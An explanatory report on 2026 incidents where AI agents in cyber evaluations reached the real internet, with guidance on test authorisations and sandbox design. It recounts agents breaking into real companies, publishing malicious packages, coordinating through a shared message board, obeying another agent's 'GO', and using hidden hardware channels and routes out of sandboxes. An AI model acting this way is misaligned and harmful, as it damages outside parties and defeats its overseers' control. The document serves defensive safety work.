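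AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### Environments built by Irregular

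In Irregular's exercises for Anthropic, a Claude model had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a flag. Anthropic meant the environments to be closed and told the model that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew the connection was open.

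Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. On 23 July it stopped all its cyber evaluations and started reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, involving six runs, the earliest from April. Models had entered the systems of three organisations, and the two that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed.

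In the incident Anthropic considered the most serious in its effects, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic added in a later assessment that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

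In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

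The first review missed a set of runs because it relied on an automated search by AI agents. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation. In one run from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. This was the oldest of the four incidents and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. It found no further incident of similar severity.

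The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain because the same partner had built all four environments. The outlet had already reported breaches involving one vendor at three laboratories. When several developers hire the same firm, a single mistake can affect all of them, and each may assume the firm has checked the connection.

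### An OpenAI training run on 20 September

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a misconfigured network filter and sent a query to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI had relied on the filter to keep the run away from outside services. The filter worked on the domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into numerical addresses.

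The chatbot query was less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, but it happened two months later, after OpenAI had begun to tighten the isolation of its research network. Adding a barrier helps only if someone sets it up correctly and rechecks it after each change.

### Four causes compared

| Cause | Case | What the operator relied on | What was true | What might have revealed it beforehand |
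|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access granted without rules | AISI | Agents would use the internet to fetch tools | They could contact anyone, and no instruction ruled it out | Asking what an agent could do to outsiders with the access |
| A boundary assumed but absent | Irregular and Anthropic | The environment had no internet connection | The connection was open | Trying to reach an outside site from inside |
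| A boundary with a weak shared part | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The package service would only supply software | Agents could use it to reach one another and the internet | Having skilled attackers test the service itself |
| A configuration error | OpenAI, 20 September | The filter would block outside services | The filter had a faulty setting | Sending forbidden requests through the filter |

The categories overlap a little, because Anthropic also calls the open connection a misconfiguration. But using that connection didn't require getting past any safeguard, whereas in September a filter was in place and failed.

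An engineer with a checklist could probably have found the first two causes and the last in an afternoon. The Hugging Face case was harder to catch because the agents used flaws that JFrog did not know about. Even without finding those flaws, OpenAI could have noticed that thousands of supposedly isolated agents depended on one service with internet access.

### Poor sandboxes or dangerous models

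In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The models had been told to attack and falsely assured that nothing around them was real. If someone had closed the connection, no outside company would have been harmed. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

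The other cases are open to the same objection, that they are evidence of careless engineering and show little about the models. AISI opened the internet to its agents, and OpenAI ran agents with powerful attack skills around a shared service. All the cyber evaluations ran without the full set of safeguards that customers' versions have.

Anthropic had taken Mythos 5's statements that it was in a simulation as evidence of what the model believed, but later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. To test those claims, researchers restarted the model from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single outputs from the incident without the preceding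 context, were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, which it calls biased reasoning. It also found that the model was reckless, meaning willing to cause harm to finish a task. The most encouraging part of the July account was that the research model had stopped once it recognised a real target. But when Anthropic restarted it from the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so the original stop may have been luck.

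Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real and assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear statement of scope might therefore have prevented the most damaging of the Irregular incidents, even with the connection open.

Poor sandboxes don't fully explain the failures, because models behaved differently in the same faulty environment. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. AISI's counts also differ by model. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included out-of-scope actions, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs and none of the 44 runs with the other five models.

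Both comparisons have limitations. In Anthropic's test, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. In AISI's test, the runs were not independent because some agents built on what an earlier one had left, and a weaker model may have stayed in scope because it lacked the skill to do anything else. Still, the differences are large enough that the environment alone probably doesn't explain them.

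OpenAI's package service would probably have been enough to contain a model that could not discover new flaws, just as AISI's open internet access had seemed acceptable with earlier models. The sandbox was therefore poor partly because the models had become too capable for it.

OpenAI's investigation found that, during training, agents sometimes received rewards for solutions they had reached by probing their surroundings or exploiting a weakness in the set-up. Such probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model. Weaknesses in the training environment may therefore have helped produce a model inclined to look for them. Anthropic, by contrast, found no increase in biased reasoning over training and could not identify a single root cause.

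The evidence is weaker for the more alarming claim that the models had aims of their own. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in its incidents. AISI could not determine when its agent understood that it was acting on real people, or to what extent it believed they were part of a fictional test. The Hugging Face case is harder to explain as too much zeal for an assigned task, because METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. But the group was still trying to work out how to pass the evaluation.

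It is also unclear how often any of this happens. Anthropic's figure is six runs out of 141,006, while AISI's is much higher, at ten out of 122. The two are hard to compare because Anthropic's total may include many runs in which the model never found a working connection, whereas AISI's agents had one from the start. Neither figure measures the risk in ordinary use, where people seldom tell a model to carry out a cyberattack and more safeguards are on.

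### The suspicion of publicity

A company might welcome a story about its model breaking into other firms' computers, because the story makes the model sound powerful. In its summary, OpenAI does stress how capable its agents had become, and calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

Evidence from outside the companies makes it very unlikely that they invented or greatly exaggerated the events. Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July, before OpenAI had linked its agents to it, so OpenAI did not control when the breach became public. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. AISI has no model to sell, so it had no sales motive to exaggerate, and GitHub, the code-sharing platform where AISI's agent was active, confirmed that some of the agent's actions violated its terms of service.

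Much of what the companies published also makes them look bad. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) could draw its account of missed warnings from OpenAI's own report. Anthropic's second assessment made Mythos 5 look worse than the first had. Companies can still influence how people read an incident, for instance by calling the behaviour an outlier or limiting what investigators may examine. Suspicion of their reports is therefore more reasonable when it concerns emphasis and omissions.

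One omission came to light in September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged not publicly disclosing an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reported that the episode renewed scrutiny of how candid AI companies are about their models' failures. A company seeking dramatic publicity would probably have disclosed the episode. The public record is therefore more likely to omit incidents than to exaggerate them, and some omissions may be unintentional, as with the January break-in that Anthropic's first review missed.

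## Writing the test authorisation

After its on-call staff let a suspicious ExploitGym run continue in June 2026, OpenAI began writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Writing a test authorisation lets a team settle these questions before the agent starts, when nobody is trying to save a half-finished experiment.

Three US agencies recommended a similar step in October 2026, in voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they advise completing a structured risk assessment before a run and starting the run only when leadership is satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs. A team should need a new one if the model, the tools or the task changes.

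### What the document should contain

The authorisation opens with the specific question the test should answer, because a broad aim such as "Assess the agent's cyber skills" could justify almost any activity. If the question is whether the agent can get from one machine to the next on a replica network, the engineers can see that it doesn't need an email account.

The authorisation then lists the exact model version, the harness and the safeguards in operation. The harness can greatly affect how a model behaves. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure while it attempted ExploitGym. That tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran in ChatGPT's production harness with its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Good behaviour in the production harness is therefore poor evidence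 that a model will behave well when tested in a bare research harness.

The authorisation should give each permitted target's address as well as its name, because a fictional target can share its name with a real company, as one of Irregular's did. It should also list the permitted actions and prohibit any others that an agent or engineer might think acceptable.

The authorisation then lists the people with access, the data the agent can read and the credentials it holds. For each credential, it states what the credential opens and when it expires. ASD recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. Each run should have its own credentials. OpenAI found that its agents had needed only a shared login, not a software flaw, to build their first message board.

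The document also needs an expiry date and specific conditions for stopping early. An engineer responding to an alert can recognise "any connection to an address not on the list" more easily than "serious misbehaviour". The document should include a default action for alerts the engineer can't interpret. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Somebody must also be able to cut off the agent's access. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that an instruction to stop does little if the agent can keep using its tools.

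Finally, one named person accepts the risk that remains. ASD addresses its guidance primarily to the senior leaders who authorise and govern cyber capability tests, such as chief information security officers and chief information officers. This puts the decision above the research team, whose members want their results. Researchers can draft the document, but the person who signs it needs the authority to refuse the test. If the document names "the security team" as the risk owner, each member may assume during an incident that somebody else is deciding.

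### Threat modelling before the run

Threat modelling means working out how a system could cause harm and changing the design before anyone uses it. ASD lists it first among four key actions and wants testers to identify how agents could misuse tools, permissions or network access. For the security exercise on the closed network, the engineers could work through the steps below, which use the agent's software installation service as an example.

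1. **List everything the agent can touch.** The replica machines are obvious. The package service is easier to forget because nobody is testing it.
2. **Ask how a skilled and persistent agent could misuse each item.** ASD's three headings help here. The service is a tool, and the agent might store files in it. If every run has permission to write to it, agents could leave messages for one another. If it has network access, an agent might send requests through it. The engineers can ask what would happen if the service had a flaw without knowing of one. The US practices, as National Law Review summarises them, tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities frequently.
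3. **Work out who would be harmed.** The list should include people with no connection to the test. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions in training or evaluation that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of the incidents reached an outside party.
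4. **Remove the access, limit it or accept the risk.** The engineers could install the necessary packages in advance and remove the service altogether. If the agent needs a wider choice, they could make the service read-only. AISI now treats internet access in the same spirit, as something its staff must actively justify.
5. **Check that each limit exists.** Someone tries the forbidden route from inside the sandbox, then signs and dates the result. Such a record would have obliged Anthropic or Irregular to look for the open connection.
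6. **Write down what remains.** The risk owner accepts it or refuses the test.

A threat model covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and OpenAI's agents soon found a way round the fixes of early July. Engineers can partly compensate by removing a whole kind of access. For example, a service that gives agents no write access is safer than one that blocks the methods earlier agents used.

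A threat model also goes out of date, as AISI's judgement about internet access did, so it needs a date and a model version just as the authorisation does.

### Why the task belongs in the authorisation

When an agent tries to exceed its access, the reason is often its task, and a list of its access won't show that. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model before the July incident. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

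The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set, and an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved before. Some difference is unsurprising, since an agent that finishes quickly has little reason to ask for help. The unsolved tasks aren't necessarily impossible, although OpenAI says that some of the tasks may have no known solution.

Test limits can make a task impossible. On 8 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to compromise the package service to get out, but failed. Four days later, another agent that needed a file it couldn't reach started the message board by leaving the first note asking other agents for help.

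AISI found a related fault in its own test. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without leaving the intended scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more creative and transgressive methods. But some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed, so better tasks would have prevented only some of the overstepping.

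Three design rules follow from these cases.

**An engineer should check that the task can be solved inside the limits** by carrying out a known solution in the same sandbox, with the same tools and blocked connections. A solution that works on her own computer proves little, because OpenAI's spreadsheet task would presumably have worked there too. AISI promised extra checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. On 1 October, it reported that it had made its promised changes, including reassessing how it designs evaluations.

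A drawback of this rule is that researchers who want to find the upper limit of a model's ability need tasks that no model has solved, and perhaps some that no person has. A team can keep such tasks but authorise them separately, with less access and closer supervision. The team would then know in advance which runs are most likely to go wrong.

The instructions should allow an agent to report that a task seems broken or that it can't finish, and such a report should not score lower than cheating. OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up, and it is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Given this option, a capable model could give up too soon and look weak. Researchers can limit this by counting such reports separately from failed attempts and repeating a sample of the tasks.

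**Effort cap.** According to OpenAI, agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning drove most of the incident, and some turned to riskier strategies as they used more. They also had more time to find the message board, so the extra reasoning alone may not explain their riskier behaviour. A cap helps in either case, because many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after obtaining the correct flag, and a limit of a few hours per task would have ended those runs. If researchers need to know what the model could do with more time, they can ask the risk owner to raise the cap after reviewing the shorter runs.

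### What written prohibitions can achieve

According to AISI, its agents had no explicit rules on social engineering or use of the open internet because it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed them. A person hired to test a company's defences would know without being told that she may not invent identities to deceive a volunteer programmer, and AISI had in effect relied on the models to behave the same way.

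Anthropic's reruns of the Opus 4.7 attack suggest that an explicit rule can change what an agent does. Written instructions may also have contributed to OpenAI's hundredfold reduction, but OpenAI changed the harness at the same time and its figure doesn't separate the two effects.

Rules also help the people running the test. If the authorisation forbids contact with outsiders, an engineer who sees an agent write to a stranger can stop the run without debating whether the message was part of the exercise. The US practices define a control incident as significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's "explicit or implicit" policies, according to National Law Review. AISI's case would probably qualify even without a written ban, but a written ban leaves less room for dispute afterwards.

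An agent can understand a rule and still break it. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent reasoned that its action was arguably unauthorised, then continued because it wanted the solution. A second agent stopped over similar doubts. According to OpenAI, a fellow agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the second agent took this as authorisation and continued.

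The second agent's mistake points to a general weakness of prompts. A model receives its operator's rules as text, and it also reads text from websites, files and other agents. Someone can exploit this by hiding instructions in that material, which is called prompt injection. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reported that ASD had said this weakness cannot be fixed and had urged controls in the harness. Built-in safeguards are no substitute when testers have reduced or disabled them, which supports ASD's warning against relying solely on prompts or built-in safeguards.

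Each prohibition should therefore be backed by a technical limit wherever possible. For example, "Do not contact outsiders" should be enforced by a sandbox with no route to them. If the test requires such a route, the authorisation should describe the remaining risk in the part that the risk owner signs. Monitoring helps, but Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned after AISI's incident that detection after the fact would not be enough (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

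### A two-week test of a coding agent

Suppose a software company has built a coding agent on an unreleased model and wants to know whether the agent can fix bugs in the company's invoicing program. The middle column below contains a vague authorisation that a busy manager might well sign, because nothing in it is unreasonable. The right-hand column gives a corrected version of each line.

| Line | Vague version | Corrected version |
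|---|---|---|
| Question | See how good the new coding agent is. | Our engineers have already fixed 60 old bugs. How many can the agent fix so that the program's tests pass and a reviewer accepts the change? |
| System | The latest version of the agent. | Model build 4.2 in harness 1.7, with all standard safeguards on. Any change to these ends the authorisation. |
| Task | Fix as many bugs as possible. | One bug per run, for at most two hours. The agent may stop and report that it cannot fix the bug or that the task seems broken. We count such reports separately from failed fixes. |
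| Permitted targets and actions | Whatever it needs to work on the invoicing program. | Read and edit a copy of the code in the sandbox, run the tests, use the packages already installed there and propose a change. |
| Prohibited actions | Anything harmful or inappropriate. | Applying a change to the live program; contacting any person or outside service; using a credential we did not issue for the run; altering the tests, logs or harness; leaving files or messages for other runs. |
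| People | The engineering team. | Ivo Brandt and Carys Lowe run the agent. Martin Szabo reviews its changes. Nobody else has access. |
| Data and credentials | Normal developer access. | Invented invoices only. The agent has its own account, which can propose changes but cannot apply them. Its credential lapses at the end of each run. |
| Boundary check | The sandbox is secure. | On 29 January, Lowe tried to reach the internet, the live program and another run from inside the sandbox. Every attempt failed. |
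| Expiry | About two weeks. | The test starts on 1 February 2027. All access ends automatically at 18:00 on 12 February. |
| Risk owner | Engineering. | Ruth Pell, chief information security officer. She accepts the risk that an unknown flaw in the sandbox lets the agent into our development network. |
| Stopping | If there is a serious problem. | Brandt or Lowe cuts off access if the agent attempts a prohibited action, if its logs stop arriving, or if neither can explain an alert within 30 minutes. Only Pell can approve a restart. |

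The tasks are easy to check because the bugs are old and their fixes are known. Before the test, Lowe applies each fix in the sandbox and runs the program's tests. If a fix fails because a package is missing, she installs the package or drops the bug. She also has to remove the later version history from the agent's copy of the code, because it contains all 60 fixes. OpenAI lists version history among the places where agents find answers they are supposed to work out.

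The credentials line follows advice from Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). Thakker opposes letting an agent borrow a person's login, because the logs then don't show which of them acted and the agent inherits everything the person can reach. If an agent works for one engineer, he would attach both identities to each request and allow only what both may do. He would also separate permission to propose an infrastructure change from permission to apply it, which is equally sensible for the invoicing program. The company should also check that the agent can't reach a refresh token, which it could exchange for new credentials after its own lapsed.

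Technical limits help enforce most of the prohibitions. The agent's account can't apply changes, the sandbox has no outside connection, and the company can store the logs and harness where the agent can't write to them. The ban on altering tests is harder to enforce because the tests are stored beside the code the agent has to edit. Szabo can address this by running each proposed change against a clean copy of the tests.

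Preparing 60 tasks will take much longer than filling in the page, and the company may decide that 20 are enough for a first answer. The corrected version also slows the team during the test. If the model's developers produce build 4.3 on the sixth day, and it fixes an irritating fault, Brandt can't simply install it. He has to ask Pell, who may want Lowe to repeat the boundary check first. Under the vague version he could have installed it at once, because "the latest version" covers any build.

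## Limiting what the system can reach

In the invoicing test, Ruth Pell accepted the risk that an unknown flaw in the sandbox would let the coding agent into her company's development network. The size of that risk depends on how engineers built the sandbox. The word can mean anything from a restricted user account on a shared computer to a sealed cluster of machines. A strong sandbox combines several layers. In November 2026 OpenAI listed three layers around its research models: sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

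### Five layers, from the inside out

The innermost layer is the permissions on the agent's processes. A process is a running program, and the operating system runs each one under a user account that can read some files, change others and start certain programs. Carys Lowe can give the coding agent an account that can edit the copy of the invoicing code but can't open the folder with the logs. This prevents ordinary overreach, such as deleting a log to save space. The agent can still do anything the account allows, and if it finds a flaw in the operating system, it may be able to give itself an administrator's permissions.

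A container gives a process its own files and its own list of running programs, so an agent inside can't see other projects on the same computer. But all the containers on a computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices, so one flaw in the kernel can expose all of them. Containers therefore depend on quick repairs to the kernel. Green (2026) points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that when OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, it did not repair a flaw in the server's Linux kernel that had been public for weeks.

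A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides a physical machine among several virtual ones. An agent that takes over the kernel inside its virtual machine controls only that machine, and needs a flaw in the hypervisor to get further. But virtual machines on the same computer share its processor and disks, and an agent whose virtual machine has an unrestricted network connection can contact anyone.

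The network boundary consists of filters outside the virtual machine that allow or drop each connection. The agent can't change these filters from inside, so they can keep working even after it has taken full control of the virtual machine. The agent can still use any connection the engineers have allowed. A filter at the edge of a cluster doesn't control traffic between machines inside it, so engineers divide large networks into segments with filters between them.

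The outermost layer is the cloud account. Companies rent servers and storage from a cloud provider, and an account's administrators can create machines, copy disks and rewrite the network filters. If the company runs its tests in a separate account, a login the agent finds there won't give it access to the customer database. Linking the accounts for convenience removes this protection. An agent that obtains an administrator's login can also undo the network boundary without attacking it, so the agent must not be able to reach those logins. Green writes that by 19 July OpenAI's agents were reading cloud secrets, the keys and passwords that programs use to manage cloud services.

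Sandboxes with the same layers can differ greatly in strength. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scoring scheme called the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which rates each layer from 0 to 4. A layer scores 0 if nothing enforces its limit and 1 if the agent's programs can ignore the limit. It scores 2 if software enforces the limit but an operator could reconfigure that software, and 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly. A score of 4 means the resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox, as with a machine that has no network device.

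The Coder executive scores the network boundary in OpenAI's July test a 2 and argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the course of the incident. That is plausible for July, but OpenAI's agents later broke through parts of a much stronger design, so poor construction can't be the whole explanation. He acknowledges that nearly all the scheme's product scores come from documentation rather than hands-on testing.

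### Credentials, connections and other agents

An agent with a stolen credential can get through several layers without exploiting a software flaw, because other systems accept whoever presents it. In the invoicing test, each credential expires when the run ends, after two hours at most. If the agent leaks one after 90 minutes, a thief has at most half an hour to use it. A credential valid for the full two weeks of the test could remain useful for days. Software can do a lot in half an hour, so each credential also needs narrow permissions.

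Engineers can also keep the credential out of the sandbox. The agent sends its request to a small program outside the sandbox, which checks it, adds the credential and forwards it. The agent then has no credential to copy and can do only what the program permits. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy gives this arrangement its top score. In August OpenAI said it had also reduced standing privileges, the permissions an account holds all the time rather than for a particular job.

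The safest rule for network connections is to block everything except a short list of approved destinations. Blocking only sites known to be dangerous fails as soon as the agent finds one that nobody thought of. The list should also specify which actions are permitted at each destination. An agent allowed to read documentation on a code-sharing site may also be able to post there unless the filter allows only reading. Even read-only access lets some information out, because each page request sends text to the site.

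Supporting services also need access limits. The September training run reached an outside chatbot through the system that looks up website addresses. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, OpenAI then restricted those lookups to approved domains and record types, and added blocks in two independent layers.

Cutting agents off from the internet doesn't separate them from one another. If a hundred agents can write to the same folder, one agent's discovery can help the other ninety-nine, and the researchers no longer have a hundred independent results. Each run therefore needs its own virtual machine, storage and credential, and no service should let it read what another run wrote. If a test requires teamwork, engineers can authorise a fixed group of agents to share information and treat the group as one system.

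Agents that share hardware are difficult to isolate from each other. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that OpenAI's agents, running in separate virtual machines, exchanged invented secrets through the physical computer they shared. OpenAI had asked them to try, and in most of these tests it had pointed them to the route or supplied a method. Most of the routes were slow. A team could give each agent its own physical computer, but this would be very expensive for thousands of agents and is probably worthwhile only for the most dangerous tests.

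### How an approved service becomes a way out

Engineers usually can't remove every connection, because agents need software and operators need records, so they approve a few services instead. OpenAI first described the environment for its July test as "highly isolated" and said that network access was limited to installing packages, which was what the engineers had intended. But an agent that took control of the package service could use the service's outside connection, and a network filter would detect only traffic from an approved source.

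The problem extends beyond package services. After July, OpenAI reduced its models' possible routes to the internet but kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard. Its red-teaming agents then found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. Logging and authentication are themselves security measures, needed to see what an agent did and to control who uses the system.

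In August OpenAI described a design rule under which compromising one workload or supporting service must not be enough to give an attacker access to the internet or other internal networks. Engineers could apply this rule to a package service by dividing the work between two servers. A download server fetches approved packages from the internet and copies them into a store. A supply server reads the store and answers the agents' requests. The supply server has no route to the internet, and a separate filter blocks its internet traffic in case somebody adds a route by mistake. The download server accepts no requests from the internal network.

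An agent that takes over the supply server then gains access to software packages but has no way out of the test environment. It could still tamper with packages that other agents install, so high-risk runs should not share a supply server. The division is also somewhat inconvenient, because an agent that needs an unlisted package has to wait for a person to add it.

The rule also applies to programs that handle an agent's work after the work leaves the sandbox. A malicious file might exploit a flaw in the program that grades it, and OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for software that an attacker could compromise this way. In the invoicing test, such software would include the program Martin Szabo uses to open the agent's proposed changes.

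### Why three barriers may be no better than one

Suppose an agent has to get through a virtual machine, a network filter and the limits on a cloud account, and each of these barriers fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in one attempt is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

If the same administrator's password controls all three barriers, and an agent obtains it once in 1,000 attempts, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000, since the chance of the barriers failing separately adds very little. That is roughly a thousand times the risk in the first calculation. Adding a fourth barrier under the same password would hardly change the result, but halving the chance that the agent gets the password would nearly halve the total risk.

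The difference matters most in large tests. Over 10,000 runs, the independent barriers would give about a 1% chance of any escape, while the team should expect about ten escapes with the shared password.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody could estimate them so exactly for a real sandbox. Agents' attempts to escape are also not independent, as throws of a die are, because an agent that finds a flaw can use it again and, if it can leave notes, tell other agents about it. After the first escape, another may be almost certain until somebody fixes the flaw.

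Shared weaknesses can be hard to see. The same engineer may have set up all three barriers on one mistaken assumption, or they may contain the same piece of software. OpenAI's red-teaming found this kind of weakness in Brotli, a data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, Node.js, Bun and Envoy all use Brotli. Node.js and Bun run server programs, and Envoy directs network traffic. A company could therefore have counted a supporting service and the traffic control in front of it as two barriers when both had the same flaw.

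A company that installed every published update would still have had the flaw. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew that it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version at the time.

### Four settings for a test

How much network access an agent needs depends on what the test measures. The main choices are no network, a stored copy of the web, a fully simulated network and live access to listed targets.

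| Setting | What the agent can reach | Effect on realism | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Files and programs in the sandbox | Little loss for self-contained work such as fixing old bugs; a large loss if a person would look things up | A connection that somebody left open |
| Stored copy of the web | Saved pages and a search tool | Good for reading and research; poor for recent events and for tasks that change a website | Gaps that make a task unsolvable, and flaws in the service that supplies the pages |
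| Fully simulated network | Invented machines, organisations and people | Good for attacks and other actions with consequences, if the simulation is convincing | An unnoticed link to the real internet, or results that depend on the agent knowing it is in a simulation |
| Live access to listed targets | Real systems whose owners have agreed | Highest, because real systems change and real people respond | Harm to the targets, or to others through them |

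A setting provides the protection listed in the table only if engineers have built it correctly. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models, like Anthropic's, had been able to reach the internet during exercises in which they were told they had no access. In one exercise, the fictional target's name was also a real domain. Designers can avoid this by using domain endings such as .test and .example, which internet standards reserve so that no organisation can register them.

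OpenAI's current approach relies on stored web pages. Many of its models are meant to browse and operate applications for users, so training them without any web pages would leave out much of what they have to learn. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the "offline world" that OpenAI presented in October 2026, a collection of indexed and saved web material. The agents keep their browsers, code environments and computer-use tools, but they can't reach live websites and can communicate only with authorised agents.

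A stored copy of web pages suits a task such as comparing the published specifications of two laptops. It is less suitable for buying one, because prices change, the shop may reject a card and a saved page can't take an order. An agent may also look elsewhere if the stored material is incomplete. On 20 September, according to Diario TI, OpenAI's agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues and began trying other routes after its search tool produced nothing useful. Builders of an offline web therefore have to check that it contains the answers.

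Simulation is better for studying harmful actions, because an agent can complete an attack without a real victim. Suppose an evaluator switches off two models' cyber classifiers, runs both models on a simulated network, and counts how often each completes an attack on a machine outside the authorised scope. The newer model does so in 30% of runs and the older one in 6%.

The figures count only completed attacks, so they reflect skill as well as willingness to attack outsiders. The newer model's rate is five times as high, but the older model may have tried and failed more often. Runs without classifiers also reveal little about the version customers use. And a model might do things in a simulation that it would not do to real people, or behave better because it suspects a test. Anthropic's reruns of its own incidents showed how much such beliefs can affect behavior. Even so, a rate of 30%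 would be a strong reason not to run the same test on the open internet.

After its live test went wrong in July, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Several of its teams worked to strengthen its security, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI could resume most evaluation work by 1 October. Staff must now justify internet access for a test.

To give a good justification, the team would name the result it can't get any other way. The invoicing test doesn't need network access, since the code, packages and old bugs are all in the sandbox. A company that wants to know how its shopping agent handles live prices could start with stored pages, then ask one shop for permission to use its website. The company would still have to find out which other services that website connects to.

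### Checking the boundary before use

When Lowe tries the forbidden routes from inside the sandbox, she should also run the same check on a machine with internet access. If the attempt fails there too, her checking tool is broken, and its result from the sandbox doesn't show that the routes are blocked.

Lowe's check can find an open connection but probably not an unknown software flaw. To find such a flaw, engineers need a red team of people or agents who will keep trying for days. But if the red team always starts inside the innermost layer, a strong inner barrier can hide a weak outer one. Suppose again that a virtual machine fails once in 100 attempts. The team would need 10,000 runs on average to get 100 attempts on the network filter behind it. If the filter also fails once in 100 attempts, the team would need a million runs to get 100 attempts on the cloud account.

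Red teams avoid this by starting some tests from an assumed breach. The engineers give the red team control of a machine, as though an agent had already broken out, and see whether the next barrier holds. A hundred such tests give the red team a hundred attempts on the filter. They can also reveal a shared weakness, such as a password for the filter that anyone controlling the machine can get.

OpenAI used both kinds of test on isolated copies of its research infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware. Teams of agents, including an upcoming Astra model for cyber work, tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary and communicate with agents they were supposed to be separate from. OpenAI gave them source code, configuration details and documents about possible vulnerabilities, so they began with far more knowledge than a test agent would normally have. In the assumed-breach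 tests, an agent started outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of its host computer. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

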